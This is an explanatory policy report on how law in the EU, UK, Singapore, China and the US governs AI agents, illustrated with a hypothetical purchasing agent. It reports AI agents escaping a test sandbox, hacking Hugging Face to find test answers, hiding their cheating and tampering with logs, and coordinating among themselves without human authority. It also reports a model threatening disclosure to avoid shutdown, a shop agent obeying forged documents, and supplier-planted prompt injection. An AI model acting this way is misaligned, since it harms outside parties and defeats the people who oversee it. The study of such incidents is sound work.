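# Rules for AI agents: limits on autonomy, learning after release, delegation and tool use

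## What AI agents are and why they raise new regulatory questions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over several steps, with limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent built on the same technology can send an email, change a file or pay an invoice itself.

Such systems spread quickly. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that 24 of them either came out or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 and 2025. They also cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents, across 1,993 companies, said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. (They add that figures of this kind are prone to hype.)

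Most AI law predates today's AI agents. Legislators wrote it for systems that produce an output, such as a credit score or a ranking of job applicants, which a person then uses. Regulators now have to work out what to require of systems that take actions themselves.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a model, the trained network that produces the agent's text, plans and decisions. A language model on its own only generates text. The software that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a working loop is called the scaffold. Some developers call it the "harness"; Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses that word for the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of what the model reads.

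According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an agent "plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats" until it finishes or needs a person. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of available tools, and the model writes the next step. If that step needs outside software, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to the software for, say, a search, a payment or a file change. The scaffold checks the request against the permissions, carries it out, and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next step.

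Anthropic gives the example of an agent handling an expense claim. The agent transcribes the receipts and submits them, and the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap, so it may ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, and then use the policy to continue. No programmer scripted that step. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, say that the user keeps "goal autonomy", meaning the user sets the goal, while the agent has "solution autonomy", meaning it works out how to achieve that goal.

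A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold for an agent that runs for weeks must let it store notes and retrieve them later. Many scaffolds also let an agent start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them tasks, which they often work on in parallel. Anthropic acknowledges that sub-agents make a job harder for users to follow, because the work no longer appears as a single thread of actions.

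A tool call has no effect until software outside the model executes it, so a regulator can set requirements for that software without first having to understand how the network works internally. Anthropic complains that policy discussion centres on the model, when an agent's behaviour also depends on the harness, the tools and the environment it runs in. The point is a good one, and the events of July 2026 support it, though Anthropic sells models and so has an interest in shifting some attention to the other components.

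Different organisations usually control these parts. A provider builds an AI model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses an AI system. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index are built on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so the company selling an agent has often not trained the model inside it. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer of a model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and that the customers may never hear of those weaknesses. Their paper reserves "deployer" for companies between the developer and the customer that adapt a model, whereas in the EU AI Act the deployer is the one who uses the system.

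### A purchasing agent

A firm of 2,000 people might hand its routine buying to an AI agent. An employee emails to ask for forty desk chairs by the end of the month. The agent reads the email, sends one sub-agent to collect quotes and another to check delivery terms, compares the results, and places an order for $9,000. It then stores a note that the supplier it used last time delivered a week late. The firm is the deployer. The company that sold it the agent and the company that trained the underlying model are both providers.

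The firm is invented, but agents like this exist. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for the company's San Francisco staff for one week in December 2025. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents closed 186 deals, and people then physically exchanged the goods.

Nobody at the firm reviewed the chair order before it went out. That may be acceptable for chairs, but it is less clearly acceptable for a $500,000 software contract, or for thirty identical chair orders placed in one night because someone forwarded the same email thirty times. An autonomy limit is a rule that sets which actions an agent may take, and how many, without a person's approval. At that limit, the rule's drafter can require an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person to allow the action.

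After six months, the agent no longer behaves quite as it did when the firm bought it. Its notes now cover hundreds of dealings and influence which suppliers it approaches. Suppose that a couple of late deliveries in March led the agent to write notes, and then further notes based on those, until it habitually passed over small suppliers. No engineer changed anything, and the model is still the one the provider tested. This is an example of runtime learning, which is any lasting change in an agent's behaviour that comes from its use after release, whether through stored memory or through changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). When runtime learning moves behaviour away from what the provider tested, the result is called drift.

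It can also be unclear who, or what, is spending the firm's money. The employee had authority to buy chairs and passed it to the purchasing agent, which passed some of it on to the sub-agents. This is called delegation. A sub-agent that only had to collect quotes may also have received the login for the ordering system. The quotes come from outsiders, and a dishonest supplier could plant text in one that makes the agent follow the supplier's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

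A rule on one of these matters (acting without approval, changing through use, or passing authority to other agents and tools) can easily leave the others unregulated. For example, if the agent stores the dishonest supplier's instruction as a note, the attack becomes a lasting change in the agent's behaviour, and a spending threshold would not catch it as long as each order stayed small.

### What earlier lawmakers took for granted

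Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that existing frameworks, especially the EU AI Act, rest on the unstated assumptions that a system's limits can be defined at release, that its risks stay roughly stable afterward, that a human user stands between its outputs and their effects in the world, and that the people involved have clearly divided roles. They consider these assumptions workable for much conventional AI but "brittle" for agents.

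The purchasing agent strains each of them. Its provider tested it with a mailbox and an ordering system, but in May the firm also connects it to travel booking, so its limits at release no longer match what it can do. Its notes change its risks from week to week. No employee reads the order before it reaches the supplier. Staufer and colleagues draw the same contrast for security, where a chatbot can write malicious code that a user must then choose to run, but an agent can break into a website directly.

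Reed and colleagues consider treating AI agents like employees, whose mistakes firms have always answered for, and give two reasons to doubt this approach. Agents fail in ways that human staff do not, which makes their failures harder to anticipate. Legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine also depends on whether someone could have foreseen the risk and what precautions they took. If nobody could foresee what the agent did, a court may find nobody at fault.

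The weight the reply deserves seems to depend on who bears the loss. A firm whose agent overpays for chairs has good reason to fix it, and a regulator has little to add. The case for new rules is stronger when the loss falls on someone who didn't choose to use the agent and had no chance to limit the harm.

### Project Vend

The best public record of an agent in something like the purchasing role comes from the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in 2025. A Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with tools for web search, email, notes and pricing. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. Staff persuaded it to issue discount codes. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, it announced an end to discounts but was offering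 them again within days. Around 1 April, for reasons Anthropic never established, it began claiming to be a person and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie.

By the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop had newer models, better tools and set procedures for quoting prices, and few weeks ended at a loss. The company still gave the agent no means of payment, so that a person would check each purchase. It also added a second agent as "CEO" to impose discipline, but this worked poorly. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. The two agents were ready to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

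Outsiders did more damage when Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*. A reporter gave the shop agent forged board documents suspending the CEO agent's powers and all for-profit sales. According to the Greek newspaper *To Vima*, the shop agent relayed the message to the CEO agent and everything became free. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at over $1,000, including a PlayStation 5.

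Nobody was hurt, and a spending cap would have contained most of the damage. These agents went wrong by giving in to customers, accepting forged paperwork and deferring to each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents in the July 2026 incident failed in nearly the opposite way. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered part of its systems. The company said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from end to end, with more than 17,000 recorded events, and it did not know who was behind it. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public.

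Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. It had been testing several models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had left off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Without being told to, the models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI published its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The incident mainly involved an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Agents working on separate tasks had found a way to leave messages for one another, which they used to keep notes, share discoveries and divide up the work. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined the message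 board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They carried on for days because they had inferred that the grading software would also check their method. It did not, so the extra work added nothing to their scores. Painter testified that they also spent days trying to hide the cheating and tried to interfere with logs.

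In one exchange relevant to delegation, an agent noted in its written reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued, although no person had given either agent that authority. Some agents refused to take part.

OpenAI's staff had chances to step in. An internal team saw signs of the messaging and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn how significant those signs were. The company also had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

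These findings may not fully apply to a purchasing agent, because the models were instructed to hack and had their safeguards off. In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the scaffold and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. That is reassuring about released products, and it also shows how little testing a model alone may reveal about an agent.

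Companies other than OpenAI also reported incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The International Bar Association's September briefing, *Artificial intelligence*, says that Meta reported a case too, and attributes both companies' incidents to internet access given by mistake.

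For someone drafting rules, the difference in behavior between these agents and the one in Project Vend matters more than the difference in scale. Spending caps and approval requirements suit an agent that is too obliging, because it will stay within them. The agents in July treated their limits as obstacles to get around. A rule that only lists permissions doesn't address that behavior unless someone also secures the software that enforces them and monitors what the agents do.

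### The calls for oversight

Politicians reacted within a day. Representative Greg Casar called on 22 July for mandatory independent safety testing and disclosure of security incidents, as the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The AI Kill Switch Act followed the next day. According to Representative Lieu's office (2026), it would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it. The advocacy group Public Citizen published an open letter asking Congress to investigate.

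In September, US lawmakers proposed rules for agents in ordinary use. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would give the US standards institute NIST a year to write standards for verifying what agents do, keeping tamper-proof logs and maintaining an inventory of every agent an organisation runs. A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet agent vendors. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pressed for mandatory independent audits and complained that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, a model it admitted was harder to monitor.

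At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted to make developers liable for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing negligence and consumer law might apply but expected years of confusing case law. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which does not depend on fault, where agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

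The International Bar Association notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves asked for more oversight or a slower pace. But two senators at the hearing worried about losing ground to China. Sabin observes that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that session, while US officials were urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI.

Few of these proposals would do much about the purchasing agent's thirty duplicate chair orders. The AI Kill Switch Act concerns catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, and Ohm's strict liability would not cover a bad purchase. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest, since the firm could keep the inventory and log it calls for. But its standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and the pressure to comply would fall mainly on companies that bid for federal contracts.

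## What existing law already requires

A drafter who wants to prevent the thirty duplicate chair orders should first check whether existing law already does, or at least determines who pays for them. The EU AI Act is a good place to start because it is the most comprehensive AI statute in force and applies to any provider that sells into the EU, wherever it is based.

### How the EU AI Act covers agents

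The EU AI Act has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate choice by legislators, who defined an "AI system" by what it does so that they wouldn't have to rewrite the definition whenever the technology changed. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

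Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element. The clause on autonomy covers both an agent that asks permission before every action and one that never asks. Accumulated memory counts as adapting after deployment. Placing an order influences a virtual environment, and also a physical one when the goods arrive.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on its help desk for the Act, takes the same position. It says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and mentions a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating their safety and security. The help desk's answers don't bind the courts, but few people seem to dispute that the definitions cover agents.

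An agent therefore usually falls under two parts of the Act. The model inside it comes under the chapter on general-purpose models, which puts duties on the company that trained the model. The complete agent is an AI system, and any duties that apply to it as a system fall on the company that sells it and the firm that uses it.

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product (such as a lift or medical device) or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. That list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

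Even for those systems, the duties have not started. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in June 2026 the Parliament and the Council adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. For almost another year, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to an agent that rejects job applicants.

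### Where the purchasing agent falls

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on how its developers built it. In their survey of nine kinds of agent, a recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk, while a finance agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

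The size of the purchase makes no difference. The $500,000 software contract is as far outside the high-risk category as the chairs, because legislators built the category around health, safety and fundamental rights, not a firm's finances. A $300 purchase might fall inside it if, for example, an employee asks the agent to find a freelance translator and the agent reads six CVs and picks one. The employment heading in Annex III includes "access to self-employment", and the uses under it include selecting people and evaluating candidates. It is arguable whether hiring a contractor through a purchasing system counts, but a careful provider would worry about it.

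The classification also depends on what the provider intended. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's description to how people actually use an agent. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would settle part of this by classifying a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

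If the final guidelines keep that approach, a lot will depend on the sales brochure. A product sold strictly for procurement stays out. An all-purpose office agent advertised for both purchase orders and shortlisting candidates comes in, apparently even at a firm that only ever buys chairs with it. (And if the firm repurposes a procurement product to screen CVs, the firm itself becomes the provider under Article 25.)

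Two other parts of the Act do apply to the purchasing agent today. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A salesperson who gets an email from the agent asking for a quote should be able to tell that an AI sent it. Article 5 bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and the Commission says that complying may require safeguards in an agent's design. The agent could conceivably breach the ban by deceiving a sole trader into a ruinous deal. But the ban applies only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely, which will rarely be the case when an agent bargains hard over chairs.

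Neither article would stop the duplicate orders.

### What Articles 14 and 26 demand

It is still useful to consider how the Act's oversight rules would apply if the agent were high-risk, because anyone drafting oversight rules for agents will be tempted to copy them.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. The provider builds some measures into the system and may specify others for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a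 similar procedure.

Most of this carries over to agents, but the power to disregard an output is harder to apply because it requires time between the output and its effect. A loan officer can ignore a number from a credit-scoring system. But when the purchasing agent's output is a tool call that places an order, the supplier may have the order before anyone at the firm has seen it. The overseer can disregard the output only if the scaffold holds the order back first, which Article 14 does not generally require.

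The EU AI Act requires human approval before action in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Legislators chose not to require such approval for other high-risk uses, where the provider decides what oversight is appropriate.

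Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system's operation. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

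Article 26's requirement to "assign" human oversight is weak because it sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee, and does not specify how often that person must look or what they should see before an agent acts. The deployer is also free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A firm that named one trained buyer as overseer of 400 agents would have a decent argument that it had complied, as long as the instructions required nothing more. A regulator could reply that such a person lacks the "necessary support", and nobody knows yet which side would win.

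Gardhouse and colleagues discuss the Act's approach to oversight as a set of duties on the providers of systems and models, and judge it ill-suited to agents that work largely without people. The Act's wording supports their view. It requires providers to make oversight possible but is much less clear about how far deployers must exercise it. A provider could satisfy most of Article 14 and still let the agent make payments, which Anthropic prevented as a precaution in Project Vend.

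Article 15 of the Act has a related problem. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, accuracy requires a standard for telling right outputs from wrong ones, and many of the tasks people give agents, such as choosing the best chair supplier, have no such standard. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in a simulated company. After Claude learned from emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A system could score highly on accuracy and still behave this way. They think robustness is closer to the real concern, though providers will find it hard to achieve.

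Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. European standards bodies are drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, another on risk management and a third on cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues expect all three to deal with agents to some extent. Most were still confidential working drafts in early 2026 and were planned to be finished at the end of the year. The Future Society, a think tank quoted by Nannini and colleagues, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

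### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act regulates the model inside an agent separately. The strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced abilities could do serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk, and the European Commission can designate others. It says a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that choice.

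The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, and providers that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Others must show compliance some other way.

Under the Code, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks arising from a model's particular abilities. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code's list of things to consider includes adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems. The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty, and must restrict or withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable. Independent external evaluators take part in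 the assessment.

The most useful requirement for agents is that providers must test a model in ways that bring out its real abilities, including with the tools and scaffolds it may later have. OpenAI's research model behaved very differently in the public ChatGPT scaffold, which is a good argument for this requirement.

The Code's mandatory list includes loss of control and hacking, which both match the July incident, but it is doubtful how much of the Code, or of the Act it rests on, would have applied. The main model involved was internal, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market.

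The Code does even less about the wasteful purchase of chairs, because it is not a systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that a model's provider can best handle some problems, such as the model reproducing sensitive training data. They think other risks appear only with a particular scaffold, set of tools and workplace, and that deployers therefore have to keep managing those risks after release.

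### Other EU law that applies now

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies whenever the purchasing agent handles information about people. This will happen constantly, because supplier emails contain names and phone numbers and the requests come from identifiable employees. The firm must have a lawful basis for using this information, use no more than it needs, and keep it secure. In practice, these duties limit what the agent may open and store, so the GDPR is the closest thing in current EU law to a rule on the agent's access to data.

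Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This might help a self-employed carpenter whom the agent has stopped approaching because of its notes on late deliveries, but it would not help a company, because the GDPR protects only people. The carpenter would also have to find out that the agent had made the decision and show that losing one customer was significant enough.

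The revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, people can claim compensation for injury, damage to their property and loss of private data. A firm whose agent buys 1,200 unwanted chairs has suffered none of these, so any claim it has would be under its contract with the agent's seller.

The laws involved also include the Cyber Resilience Act, the Data Act and rules for particular sectors. Because there are so many, Nannini and colleagues recommend that a provider first list all of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, and only then ask which laws apply. The same list would help people drafting new rules separate actions that some law already governs from those that none does, a distinction the word "agent" doesn't make.

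### Whether agents need a legal category of their own

The Commission's view is that current definitions suffice, and they do cover the purchasing agent, which is clearly an AI system. But the agent falls outside the high-risk list, and a new definition of "agent" would not change that unless it came with new duties.

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, take a middle position. They would keep agents within the category of AI systems but give them distinct obligations, because agents plan and act across many outside systems and new risks arise when several agents interact. They want oversight to focus on what they call the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and passes work between them. In the purchasing example, that would mean examining how the main agent hands tasks and logins to its sub-agents, as well as the model that writes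 their text.

They also make two proposals for contract law. The first is a "traffic light" system, in which the permission an agent needs depends on the risk of the task. A firm might treat routine furniture purchases as green, the software contract as amber (a person must approve it), and the sale of its premises as red. The second is a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

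There is a reasonable case for creating a separate category for agents. Duties could then depend on what an agent has the power to do, whatever its field, so an agent able to spend $500,000 would face some control even though procurement is not on the Annex III list. Gardhouse and colleagues call the existing assumptions brittle and want policymakers to change course "and soon", and a separate category would give legislators a chance to replace those assumptions.

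The main difficulty with a separate category for agents is defining it. The Commission calls the boundary between agents and other AI "blurry and still evolving", and a provider facing heavy duties would have a strong incentive to design a product that falls just outside the category. The same system could also end up under two overlapping sets of rules. Legislators can get most of the benefit without defining an agent, by attaching new duties to existing AI systems that carry out certain actions, such as making payments. Hacker and Holweg's approach therefore looks better, at least until someone finds a harm that only a separate category would address.

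### The United Kingdom

UK regulators have spent 2026 explaining how existing law applies to AI agents. The regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), describes each regulator's current work and how existing law applies to "personal AI agents". On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers that sets out what the regulators expect of firms bringing such agents to market.

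These documents mainly concern agents that individuals use to shop or manage money, rather than a firm's purchasing agent. A joint statement cannot create new legal duties, but in this one the regulators make clear that they consider their existing powers to apply to agents, which makes it harder for anyone to plead ignorance later.

An earlier DRCF paper on agents, from the spring, is more relevant to the purchasing agent's problems. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) picked out several themes from it. Businesses should set clear thresholds for when an agent must defer to a person. Human involvement in significant decisions must be more than rubber-stamping. Agents should produce auditable records and, like employees, should get only the data they need.

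The financial regulator, the FCA, has gone into more detail for its own sector. Its web page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), from late November, gives its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator said agents need clear limits to protect consumers and described good and poor practice.

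The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is still gathering facts. Its call for evidence ran from 8 October to 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests under six themes, ranging from three on fairness to eight on transparency. The ICO asked how organisations keep users' sessions separate, and whether their logs record an agent's identity alongside each action in a form that reveals tampering. It also asked whether uncertainty about data protection had delayed or stopped any deployments.

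Such a log would show which sub-agent placed the thirty orders. But the ICO's powers cover only personal data, and it admits that policy alone cannot solve many of these problems.

The answers will feed into an ICO statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account where relevant. Meanwhile, the UK GDPR binds anyone whose agent handles personal data and requires safeguards for significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The ICO's Richard Nevinson has said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

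### Singapore

Singapore's guidance fits the purchasing agent best. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, with advice under four headings: assess and bound the risks at the start, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help end users act responsibly.

Much of this advice is specific enough to apply directly. Organisations should limit each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should decide when a person must approve an action, particularly if it is high-stakes or hard to reverse, and check that approvers have not started agreeing automatically. They should test agents before release, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterward. A firm that followed the advice would probably have caught the duplicate orders, either at an approval step or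 through monitoring.

The framework is voluntary. A firm that ignores it breaks no rule but is still legally responsible for what its agents do. The framework is mainly useful to drafters elsewhere as a list of controls that a government has already put into words. It is too new to have produced much evidence on whether firms that adopt those controls have fewer accidents.

### China

China has binding rules for AI services, but the best-known ones largely do not cover agents that a company uses internally. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies that use the technology without offering it to the public. Labelling rules for AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Both sets of rules deal with content,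 and neither requires a person's approval before a system acts.

China's older, more general laws have a wider scope. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse a decision made by a machine alone if it has a major effect on them. It also requires organisations to set reasonable limits on who can work with personal data. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require those logs to record who authorised an agent's actions.

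Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law also binds parties to the contracts they make through automated systems. By default, then, the firm that sent thirty orders would have to pay for the 1,200 chairs.

### The United States

US federal law has a similar rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to initiate an action without a person reviewing it at the time. Courts may not deny a contract legal effect solely because such an agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. The firm probably owes for all thirty orders under US law too, unless ordinary contract law on mistakes excuses it.

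That rule puts the loss on the party best able to prevent it, which weakens the case for a special regulation on duplicate purchases. The rule does not protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, who have no contract with anyone involved.

Congress has passed no general AI statute. One of the bills before it, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, would set up a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The White House has mostly opposed regulation, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test and monitor the "high-impact" AI they use and keep it under human oversight.

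Security agencies have issued advice for private firms. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* summarises the recommendations as least-privilege access (only the access the current task needs), rigorous monitoring, phased deployment and "mandatory human approval for high-risk actions". The agencies recommend that organisations make this approval mandatory for their agents, but the guidance does not oblige them to do so.

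### Controls by jurisdiction

The table covers the laws and guidance described above. "Binding" includes duties with a fixed future start date, "advisory" means officials recommend the control, and "absent" means none of these documents requires or recommends it. The EU has two columns because its requirements depend heavily on whether an agent is high-risk.

| Control | EU, high-risk agent | EU, purchasing agent | UK | Singapore | China | US federal (private firms) |
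|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before significant actions | Absent, but binding for remote biometric identification | Absent | Advisory | Advisory | Absent | Advisory |
| Human oversight while the agent runs | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Absent | Advisory | Advisory | Absent | Advisory |
| Safeguards for significant automated decisions about people | Binding | Binding | Binding | Advisory | Binding | Advisory |
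| Action logs | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Absent | Advisory | Advisory | Binding for network logs only | Advisory, as part of monitoring |
| Limits on access to data | Binding for personal data | Binding for personal data | Binding for personal data | Advisory | Binding for personal data | Advisory |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Binding | Binding | Advisory | Advisory | Binding for labels on content from public services | Absent |

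## Defining which agents and actions a rule covers

A regulator who wants to fill the gaps in the rules for the purchasing agent must first decide which systems a new rule covers. The rule can depend on what a system can do, the field it works in, how much it may do unsupervised, or the particular action it takes. Each of these triggers covers different firms and leaves them different ways to avoid the rule.

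Borrowing terms from existing rules won't settle which agents and actions a new rule should cover. Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Penn State, compared thirteen laws, strategies and guidance documents on agents. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), these documents share words such as "autonomy" and "oversight" but appear to differ sharply in what those words mean in practice.

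### What the system can do

A capability trigger covers any system above some level of ability. California's SB 53, a 2025 safety law, roughly fits this description. According to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025), the law focuses mostly on developers of very large models and puts no obligations on deployers. This approach is attractive because duties begin before anyone is harmed and fall on companies that can afford to comply.

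A size threshold misses weaker systems with powerful access. A small model that has the login for the ordering system can waste $500,000 as easily as a large one. A developer can also stay under the threshold by training a slightly smaller model.

Legislators can define the systems a rule covers by their abilities instead of their size, but a firm can then avoid the rule by leaving out one of the listed abilities. California's SB 1106, a bill to define "agentic artificial intelligence" in state law, ran into this problem. The June 2026 version covered only "stochastic" AI (systems whose output involves chance) that could pursue multistep goals by splitting up or delegating the work, act through tools or accounts, and reach outside its own network or command shell. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), quotes objections from the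 Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, that enforcers would have to establish how random a system was, and that a system that carried out tasks and used outside services would escape the definition if it could not also leave the network.

The group's own alternative could also have been avoided, because it required "multiple coordinated AI agents" and a firm could have used just one. An expert group at the OECD has tried to distinguish "AI agents" from "agentic AI", and the wording the committee quotes generally reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several agents. Chinese guidelines from May 2026, as reported by China's State Council, define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. If a system must have all five capabilities, a sub-agent that collects quotes and doesn't retain them afterward might not count.

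According to the committee's analysis, such a definition should be simple and broad, because businesses need to know whether a law covers them and legislators find it easier to narrow a broad term later than to widen a narrow one. Within eighteen months, California's definition of AI appeared in 13 sections of its codes. The bill's author replaced the June wording in July, but the new text breaks off at "operating outside its own", with no noun. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) records that an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August.

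### The field it works in

The EU AI Act's high-risk list mainly classifies systems by what they are used for, so it covers an agent used in recruitment. This approach lets lawmakers tailor duties to known hazards. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the examples of road safety for self-driving cars and protection from harmful content for classroom assistants.

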